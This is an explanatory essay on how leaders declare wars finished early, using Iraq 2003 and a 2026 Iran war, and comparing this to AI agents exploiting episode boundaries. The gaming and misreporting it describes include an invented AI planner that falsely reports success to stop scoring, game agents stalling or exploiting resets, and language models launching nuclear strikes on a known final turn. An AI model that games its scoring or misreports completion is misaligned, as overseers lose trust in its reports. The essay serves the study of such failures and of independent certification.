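Several US agencies studied what might go wrong after Saddam Hussein's fall, but little of their work reached the war plan. The State Department's Future of Iraq project, for example, produced a 1,200-page document. The document proposed many ambitious ideas but no comprehensive plan for managing the country, according to the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR, 2006). Other planning groups shared little information with one another.

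RAND blames two assumptions that reinforced each other. Senior officials expected a stable country whose people would welcome US forces, and senior commanders expected civilians to take charge once the fighting ended. Franks wrote in his memoirs that he wanted Washington to handle "the day after" while he handled the war. His headquarters planned for Phase IV, but gave it far less time and fewer resources than major combat.

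Some military planners saw the problem in time. In February 2003, the staff of the ground forces looked for ways their plan could fail, and some concluded that a quick victory would work against the war's larger aims. The campaign was designed to break the regime's control of the country, so it would leave a period with nobody in control, when terrorists could enter and crime could spread. They recommended planning to guard the borders and important sites.

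Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, kept the combat plan. The Iraqi army was still the greatest immediate threat to his troops, and he had too few troops to defeat it and also be in position for Phase IV, the postwar phase. He accepted the risk early in that phase but had his staff write a follow-up plan.

Other preparations came too late. In December 2002, observers at a military exercise noticed that the plans contained little detail about the postwar period. The military set up a task force to fix this, but the main planners outranked the one-star general in charge, and the task force had disbanded by the end of March. A civilian reconstruction office began work in January 2003, two months before the invasion, and did not see the war plans until shortly before the war started. Central Command finished its own detailed reconstruction plan at the end of April,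 after the looting, and the plan came with no additional troops or equipment.

Rumsfeld later denied discouraging this work. SIGIR's *Hard Lessons Endnotes* quotes him as saying that he recalled giving no guidance that anyone could interpret as a request not to plan for Phase IV.

### What followed the speech

The Defense Department counted about 140 US military deaths in Iraq before the speech and nearly 4,500 in total by the time the troops left in December 2011. About 3.3 Americans died per day during the six weeks of the invasion, compared with 1.4 per day afterward, but the later period lasted about 75 times as long.

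The number of Iraqi deaths is much less certain. Iraq Body Count, a project that collects reports of individual deaths, documented well over 100,000 civilian deaths from violence through the end of 2011, roughly 7,000 of them before the speech. It misses deaths that nobody reported. Hagopian and colleagues (2013) surveyed 2,000 Iraqi households and compared death rates before and after the invasion. They estimated that the war caused about 405,000 deaths by mid-2011, including indirect ones, such as those from failing health care. Their 95% uncertainty interval runs from 48,000 to 751,000.

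The legal occupation lasted a little under 14 months, much less than the war. The United States and the United Kingdom governed Iraq through the Coalition Provisional Authority from May 2003 until June 28, 2004. The authority had only half its planned staff, and many stayed only briefly. According to RAND, ordinary Iraqis lived for months in a basically lawless society, where insurgents and criminal gangs could organize freely.

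US combat operations officially ended for a second time in August 2010, under President Barack Obama. The last troops left 16 months later, but US forces returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized much of northern Iraq.

Later official histories were harshly critical. *Hard Lessons*, SIGIR's history of a reconstruction effort that had received more than $50 billion in US funds, concludes, among other things, that large-scale reconstruction needs security to succeed, whereas Franks had argued that there could be no security without reconstruction and other civic work.

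The Army's own history of the 20 months after the speech, *On Point II* (Wright and Reese, 2008), concludes that the US force was large enough to destroy the regime but not to replace it with the kind of state Washington wanted. It says the Army should have insisted on better planning for Phase IV. A second Army history, published in 2019, concludes that Iran appears to be the war's only victor.

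### The war as an episode

Whether the campaign counted as a success depended on where the episode ended. It was a great success if the episode ended with Phase III, since the coalition had defeated the Iraqi army and overthrown the government in about three weeks, and the plan had allowed 90 days. But the work was unfinished if the episode included Phase IV, because hardly any of the conditions required for that phase had been met.

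The measures used in Phase III also favored an early end. Commanders could easily see whether they had captured Baghdad or destroyed an enemy division. It was much harder to tell whether Iraq could maintain its own security, and no commander was clearly responsible for making sure that it could. RAND concludes that Central Command tended to treat major combat as an end in itself, and adds that the resulting operation arguably made a stable, reasonably democratic Iraq harder to achieve.

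Several people stood to gain from an early ending. Bush faced an election 18 months later, and *Major Iraq fighting over, says Bush*, a Reuters report in Dawn, said the speech was certain to give his campaign powerful pictures. Franks retired soon after major combat, on the grounds that a new commander should oversee all of Phase IV. Iraqis had the most to lose from a bad Phase IV but had no part in deciding when Phase III ended.

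### How well the comparison holds

An agent that calls a finish tool usually stops working, but American troops stayed in Iraq and kept fighting after Bush's speech. Voters could also still judge him on what happened afterward. More than 1,000 Americans had died in Iraq by the November 2004 election, but he still won.

Bush also acknowledged much of the remaining work in the speech, so its text is closer to an agent's accurate report of unfinished work than to a false claim of completion. The banner is easier to criticize, although the ship had accomplished its own mission. The White House benefited from the ambiguity about whose mission the banner meant and, by McClellan's account, had helped make the sign.

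Some commentators have suggested a legal reason for the wording. The Third Geneva Convention requires countries to release prisoners of war without delay once active hostilities end, so declaring the whole war over could have obliged the United States to free captured Iraqi soldiers. This would explain why Bush declared an end only to "major combat operations". It is compatible with Fleischer's explanation that the White House knew fighting was continuing, and both suggest that the White House chose the narrow wording for reasons other than exaggerating success.

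The comparison is weakest on causation. Many historians attribute the insurgency mainly to the shortage of troops or to the policies of the occupation. On May 23, 2003, for example, the Coalition Provisional Authority dissolved the Iraqi armed forces, which left many trained and armed men without work. This decision would have done the same damage if Bush had never given the speech.

A less famous decision by Franks is a better example of ending too soon. The war plan called for reinforcements to keep arriving until the coalition had met its end-state objectives. Franks stopped the deployment of the Army's 1st Cavalry Division as soon as US forces entered Baghdad in April, although the coalition had not met those objectives. He treated the end of Phase III as the end of the buildup, while looting was spreading and the coalition had too few soldiers to stop it. Even with another division,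 the force would have been far below the 500,000 implied by the experience in the Balkans.

### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

A government can also manipulate the end of a war by refusing to stop when it is losing. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, a phrase economists use for failing banks that make very risky loans. The bank survives if the loans succeed. Otherwise, its owners lose little more than they would have lost anyway, and depositors or the government bear the rest of the loss.

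Downs and Rocke (1994) applied the idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. Citizens know less than their leader about whether a war is worth fighting, so they judge the leader largely by the result. The threat of removal after a defeat discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives them a reason to continue.

In an invented example, a country can accept a moderate defeat now or fight on with a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of disaster. The leader loses office after any defeat.

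| Outcome | Value to the country | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a moderate defeat | −10 | −1 |
| Fight on and win (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Fight on and suffer a disaster (90%) | −20 | −1 |
| Expected value of fighting on | −18 | −0.9 |

The leader does better by fighting on, even though the country does better by accepting defeat. Because a disaster is no worse for the leader than a moderate defeat, any chance of victory above zero is enough to make fighting on the leader's better choice. If voters let a leader who settled keep office half the time, settling would be worth −0.5 to the leader, who would then need at least an even chance of winning to justify fighting on.

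Like the StarCraft II agent that played for a draw, the leader avoids a loss by prolonging the contest. The agent could tie by surviving until the time limit, but a leader usually has no such deadline and needs the war to improve.

Goemans (2000) argues in *War and Punishment* that the incentive depends on the type of government. A democratic leader who loses a war may lose office but can normally expect a safe retirement. A highly repressive dictator can often survive a moderate defeat by suppressing opponents. Leaders of regimes in between are in the most danger. They exclude much of the population from power but cannot fully repress it, so even a moderate defeat can lead to exile, prison or death.

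Goemans supports this with data on how leaders fared after wars since the early nineteenth century, and with a detailed study of the First World War. Germany, one of the in-between regimes, did not reduce its war aims as its prospects worsened. In early 1917 it began unrestricted submarine warfare, although its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war.

Fear of punishment is hard to separate from optimism as a motive, however. The German naval staff had predicted that the submarines would force Britain to seek peace within about five months, and leaders who believed this could have taken the same gamble purely for the good of the country. Historians can compare what leaders knew with what they did, but they seldom have clear evidence of private motives.

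Croco (2011) adds in *The Decider's Dilemma* that citizens are more likely to punish a leader for losing a war if that leader, or someone from the same political camp, started it. A successor from outside that camp can therefore find it easier to stop fighting, because they do not have to win to avoid blame.

Bush's decision in 2007 to send more than 20,000 additional troops to Iraq fits the pattern only partly. He had started the war and it was going badly, but he could not run for president again. Fear of losing office therefore cannot explain the decision, though concern for his reputation might. Violence fell sharply over the following year, and historians still disagree about how much of the decline the extra troops caused.

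### Victory claims in the 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Two days later, President Donald Trump named four aims: to destroy Iran's missiles and its capacity to build them, destroy its navy, make sure it never obtained a nuclear weapon, and stop it from arming and directing militant groups abroad (Axios, *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes*, 2026). Trump expected the campaign to take four to five weeks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters, "This is not Iraq. This is not endless."

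Claims of success began within days. Sherman (2026) compiled them for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On March 7, Trump wrote that the United States had already won. On March 9, he called the war "very complete, pretty much", while the Defense Department posted that it had "only just begun to fight". On March 11, he said that the war had been over in the first hour and that the United States had to finish the job. On March 15, he said he was still not declaring it over.

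On April 7, Trump agreed to a two-week ceasefire and called it a "total and complete victory". Iran claimed victory too, as TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reported. Peace talks failed within days, and Trump announced a naval blockade.

By then, the war had created a new condition for ending it, which was reopening the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had largely closed this narrow waterway, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Price (2026), in *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted*, points out that reopening the strait was not an original aim, because it had been open before the war. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a foreign policy institute, told PolitiFact that Iran's new control over the strait was the most meaningful setback for the United States.

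Hopes for an early end to the war quickly raised stock prices. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had fallen nearly 10% below its January record by late March. It reached a new record in mid-April, around the time Trump said the war would end "very soon", according to Newswav's *All the times Trump said the war in Iran was over*. Investors were also responding to the ceasefire and the prospect of more oil, so the rise does not show how much his statement alone affected prices.

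### A letter about a 60-day limit

One declaration may have had a legal benefit. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, generally requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval to withdraw them after 60 days. On May 1, 2026, exactly 23 years after Bush's speech, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities that had begun on February 28 "have terminated". His reason was that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since April 7.

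The letter still described the threat from Iran as "significant", PBS reported, and NOTUS noted that it did not say the United States was withdrawing its forces. The blockade continued. A letter published by the office of Senator Kaine, a Democrat, called Trump's statement false on the grounds that a blockade is itself a form of hostilities and both sides had continued to use lethal force.

The effect on the time limit depends on how one interprets the ceasefire. Hegseth had told senators that the clock could "pause or stop". Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) explained that declaring hostilities over would in effect reset the clock, and Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* reported that the administration planned to reset it if fighting resumed. The table applies each interpretation, counting from February 28 for simplicity.

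| Interpretation | Days used by May 1 | Days left if fighting resumed |
|---|---|---|
| The ceasefire paused the clock | 38 | 22 |
| The ceasefire ended the hostilities | Clock reset | 60 |
| The blockade counts as hostilities | 62 | None |

If a ceasefire resets the clock, a president could fight for 59 days, stop, and later begin another 60 without asking Congress. This resembles the incentive in Road Runner, where losing a life gave the agent a fresh start. But a ceasefire also saves lives, so a president may have good reasons for one besides resetting the clock.

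On May 7, US aircraft struck Iran's Qeshm port and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official told Axios that the United States did not regard the strikes as restarting the war or breaking the ceasefire (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026).

### A second "Mission Accomplished"

On June 17, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. It declared an immediate and permanent end to all military operations and called for reopening the strait, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here's what has happened between the US and Iran*. It also allowed 60 days to negotiate a final nuclear agreement. Trump said the memorandum achieved everything the United States had set out to accomplish. Three weeks later, he said he no longer wanted to deal with Iran and that, as far as he was concerned, "it's over".

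Threats and talks alternated through the summer. In early August, Trump called off newly planned attacks, hoping to renew negotiations (Lidman, 2026). The 60 days ran out on August 17 without a final agreement. The Washington Examiner's *Trump indicates US won't seek memorandum of understanding extension* (2026) called the date largely symbolic because the deal had already mostly collapsed. Two days later, Trump announced a campaign of economic warfare.

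On August 26, Trump posted an image of himself above two signs. One read "Mission Not Accomplished 2001–2021" and showed Bush. The other read "Mission Accomplished 2026" and showed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, whom Israeli airstrikes had killed. Mediaite's *Trump Declares 'Mission Accomplished' in Iran* (2026) pointed out that Iran's government had survived under Khamenei's son and still tightly controlled the strait. The USS Abraham Lincoln was also back in the news. It had been deployed to the Middle East since the previous November, and its sailors were complaining about conditions on board.

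The results at six months were mixed when measured against the aims of March 2. Price says that the United States succeeded tactically in weakening Iran's military but had not met other key aims. About 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, which Iran could use for a weapon, probably still lay beneath three sites that the United States and Israel had bombed in 2025. In the June memorandum, Iran had repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and agreed to dilute its most highly enriched uranium. PBS reported that it was unclear whether the two sides had made any progress on the details before talks broke down.

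By late November, the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on November 23 that negotiations had stalled, the US blockade continued, and Iran was still claiming attacks on ships in the strait. The Houthis, a Yemeni group backed by Iran, were repeatedly attacking Saudi Arabia. Iran said it could quickly restore safe passage if the United States lifted its sanctions and the blockade and honored the June memorandum. The next day, Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026) reported that Iran had ordered the strait closed further "day by day".

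## Evidence on how military AI treats the end of a scenario

Governments can gain from announcing that a war's main task is finished, but there is no public record of a military AI system doing anything similar in an exercise, a simulation or a real operation. Militaries publish little about how their systems fail in tests, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that it has never happened. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives a fictional example, from an episode of *Star Trek*, of a machine that stops trying to win and plays for an endless stalemate. The StarCraft II agent that hid its buildings did something close to this, but in a commercial video game.

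### The drone that attacked its operator

One well-known story sounds like a military case. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater, is the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of its May 2023 conference in London, where Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force spoke. Willison (2023) quotes the passage about a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. In this account, training had taught the drone that destroying sites was the preferred outcome, so it treated the operator's refusals as interference and attacked the operator.

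No such test took place. Hamilton later told the Society that he had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military and that "We've never run that experiment". Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces his correction, in which he also says the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, real or simulated.

Even in its original form, the story is about a person's veto. The drone would gain by carrying out more strikes in the time available, not by changing when the exercise stopped.

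### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

The nearest experimental evidence is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tested commercial language models rather than military systems. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in total.

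Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but the software gave each option a value. Surrender was −95, a full conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the higher value generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

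Nine of the games were "open-ended", with no deadline in the scenario and a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns. The models were told the deadline, and the side with more territory at that point won. The table excludes wins and losses from games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average value of chosen action, open-ended → deadline |
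|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 → 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 → 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 → 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved much differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Claude was about equally aggressive with and without a deadline, and its win rate fell in deadline games mainly because GPT-5.2 was a more dangerous opponent. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline.

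Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, and two ended on the final turn with a nuclear strike that won outright. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike. In another game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to attack major cities and won outright.

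The rules help to explain these late gambles. If both sides use tactical nuclear weapons, each loses about 23% of its conventional forces that turn. In an all-out exchange, each loses 70%. A side that escalates mid-game has to fight on with its remaining forces and face retaliation. Neither affects the result on the last turn, because only territory counts, and a side that is behind will lose anyway unless it gains ground immediately.

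The models responded to the deadline, but the software fixed the final turn, and no model could postpone it or declare the crisis over. A model could end a game early by winning outright, as the rules intended, or by surrendering, which none did. GPT-5.2's late strikes are therefore more like the simulated Hopper robot's leap just before its time ran out than like an agent raising its own time limit.

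The result still matters for testing, because GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious to anyone who had watched only its open-ended games. When it played itself without a deadline, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent.

### How much of the change was due to the deadline?

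Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games were about keeping allies and about rising and declining powers. In one deadline scenario, defeat meant the end of the government and "all options must be considered". In another, models were told that success required decisive nuclear action. Those instructions might make any model escalate more, even without a deadline. Payne replies that the deadline is the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Payne also mentions early rounds of the nuclear scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. That would be a much better comparison, but the nine open-ended games in the results don't include that scenario.

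The "open-ended" games also had a last turn that the models knew about. On turn 40 of one of them, Claude signaled that it would only move nuclear weapons forward, then threatened to attack major cities. It gave its "catastrophic" position as the reason and didn't mention the turn limit in the passage Payne quotes. But the move looks much like GPT-5.2's gambles, so the two conditions may differ less than their names suggest.

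The sample is small. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with a deadline. If the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of this would be 28/924, or about 3%. That is suggestive, but the calculation treats the games as independent and ignores differences in scenario and opponent. For example, GPT-5.2 played Gemini five times with a deadline and only once without one.

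Another problem is the random accidents that Payne added to imitate the confusion of war. When a side chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. A critical post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only escalate a crisis and that there were 46 of them in 21 games. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, with values of 950 and 725. Those choices were still far above its usual level without a deadline, so the accidents exaggerate the outcome more than the change in behavior.

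League and Dawson question whether the models caused the escalation. In their war game, AI players found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers explicitly gave one side the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. In Payne's minerals scenario, the deadline came with such a goal, because whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything. The goal may therefore have contributed as much to the escalation as the time limit did.

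League and Dawson can't say which difference mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a third explanation, that the text used to train language models contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario could separate the effect of goals from the effect of menus. Adding versions with and without a deadline would also test Payne's result.

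### The last turn in human war games

People also exploit the clock in military simulations. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) describes a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computer game the US Navy once used for training. He kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were on their way, so he turned on his radars and shot at them. He used the clock to get information, but he didn't affect when the game ended.

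Professional war-gamers seem to have written more about games that stop too soon than about how players behave on the last turn. Weuve and colleagues list "too short" scenarios as a common fault, because they end before the results of the players' decisions appear. They also warn that when designers leave goals unstated, a player may be able to win by starting a global war.

The clearest description of reckless last turns comes from a hobby designer. Delta Vector (2026) argues that players who know when a game will end can leave their troops completely exposed to seize an objective, because the game will end before the enemy can destroy them. The designer writes that no real commander would do this.

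An unpredictable ending makes such a move less attractive. In an invented example, rushing an objective gains one point if the game ends before the enemy can reply and loses two points if it doesn't. If the game ends after this turn with probability h, the rush is worth

h − 2(1 − h) = 3h − 2.

On a known last turn, h is 1 and the rush gains a point. If the players roll a die after each turn and stop on a five or six, h is one third and the rush loses a point on average. Removing the limit causes other problems. Hollandspiele's *player driven time pressures* recounts a player's complaint to the designer that without a turn limit both sides could sit still forever.

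Human players may also gamble when they are losing, even if the game is not about to end. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) reports on 15 war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the China team's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. The report describes this, too, as gambling for resurrection. The finding suggests that GPT-5.2's late strikes may have depended on its losing position as well as on the deadline. But war games can exaggerate such behavior because, as League and Dawson note, they give players a strong bias toward action.

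### Two plans for the same campaign

An AI planner could respond to a boundary in the same way if its scoring stopped when the fighting ended. In an invented example, a planner chooses between two campaign plans. The fast plan uses a small force and defeats the enemy army in 30 days. The slow plan takes 60 days because it waits for the troops who will guard cities and borders afterward. Each plan earns 100 points for defeating the army and loses one point per day of fighting. If scoring continues after the fighting, the plan also loses five points for each month the country is not secure.

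| Plan | Score at the end of major combat | Insecure months in the next 24 | Score after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70 | 18 | −20 |
| Slow | 40 | 6 | 10 |

The fast plan leads by 30 points when major combat ends and trails by 30 points two years later. If the insecure months are spread evenly, the fast plan loses 3.75 points a month and the slow plan loses 1.25, so the fast plan's lead shrinks by 2.5 points a month and disappears after 12 months. A planner that knows scoring will end within a year should choose the fast plan.

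Now suppose that scoring ends as soon as the planner reports that the end state has been reached, and nobody checks the report. Neither plan has made the country secure when the fighting stops, but reporting success immediately prevents further deductions. With a false report, the planner gets 70 points from the fast plan or 40 from the slow plan. If it lets scoring continue, the slow plan gets 10. Its best choice is again the fast plan, now with a false report. Extending scoring to 24 months makes no difference, because the planner can end it on the first day.

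### Who certifies the end, and on what evidence

Suppose a reviewer catches a false report with probability d. When that happens, the score stays open for the full 24 months and the planner loses another 30 points. With a false report, the fast plan is worth 70 − 120d on average and the slow plan 40 − 60d.

| Chance of catching a false report | Fast plan, false report | Slow plan, false report | Slow plan, no false report |
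|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | −26 | −8 | 10 |

Choosing the slow plan and reporting honestly becomes the best option once the reviewer catches more than half of all false reports. The extra penalty is necessary. Without it, a planner facing a reviewer who caught 80% of false reports would choose the slow plan but still report success at once, because that would be worth 16 points on average instead of 10.

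The reviewer should therefore be independent of both the planner and the people who want the plan to succeed. War-gamers already have a similar rule. Guidance from Professional Wargaming tells organizers not to let a game's sponsor or main stakeholders judge its results, and recommends an independent review board. Weuve and colleagues list "declaring victory" among the ways a game's analysis can fail, and say analysts need enough independence from politics to give an accurate assessment.

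If the planner supplies all the data, an independent reviewer may only be approving the planner's account. The designer should write down the conditions for ending the campaign before it starts, collect evidence from sources the planner can't alter, and require the conditions to hold for a set period. For example, the rule could require six consecutive months in which local police keep attacks below a set level without foreign help. Counting only the attacks that the planner's own side records would give the planner a reason to record fewer.

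In this example, the score favors the slow plan only if scoring continues for more than 12 months after the fighting. A real designer would need to estimate how long a plan's harmful effects take to appear. Any fixed closing date also creates a new boundary. If scoring closed after 24 months, a planner could pay armed groups to stay quiet until then and leave the next government to deal with them. To discourage this, the final score could include an estimate of the country's future security, much as the fix for training time limits adds the estimated value of continuing. The designer could also choose the closing date at random, as in the war game that ends on a die roll.

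### Would a two-year score be any use?

A military planner could object that a score that isn't final for years comes too late and reflects too much besides the plan. By then, commanders have moved on and the next campaign may have begun. Elections, neighboring countries and other officials' decisions also affect the result. In Iraq, for example, the occupation authority dissolved the army after major combat had ended, and in a score based on the first two years, the consequences would have counted against the war plan.

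The noise could easily hide the difference between the two invented plans. Suppose events outside the plan give each two-year score a standard deviation of 60 points. If a military tried each plan once, the slow plan would come out ahead only about 64% of the time. To rank the plans correctly 95% of the time, the military would need to average the results of about 22 wars under each plan. If scores at the end of major combat had a standard deviation of only 10 points, a single trial of each plan would put the fast plan ahead at that point 98% of the time. The early score would therefore be much less noisy, but it would almost always favor the plan with the worse expected result two years later.

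This is a strong objection to training a planner on the results of real wars. Simulations can supply thousands of campaigns, but repetition removes only random error. If the simulation underestimates how quickly order collapses after a government falls, every run will be biased toward the fast plan. League and Dawson make the same point about repeated runs of a single AI model, comparing them to weighing a steak many times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

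A more practical approach is to score the plan a few weeks after the fighting on signs that should predict later security, such as how many police are still at work and whether troops are guarding important sites. The designer can then use the two-year results to check how well those signs predicted security. The planner might still learn to improve the signs without improving security, so the designer would have to revise them as results came in.

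The objection is much weaker against independent certification, which is useful even if scoring ends early. A reviewer can check a report of success one month after the fighting without waiting for the two-year result. But certification cannot replace a longer scoring period or good early signs, because even an honest planner would choose the fast plan if scoring ended after one month.
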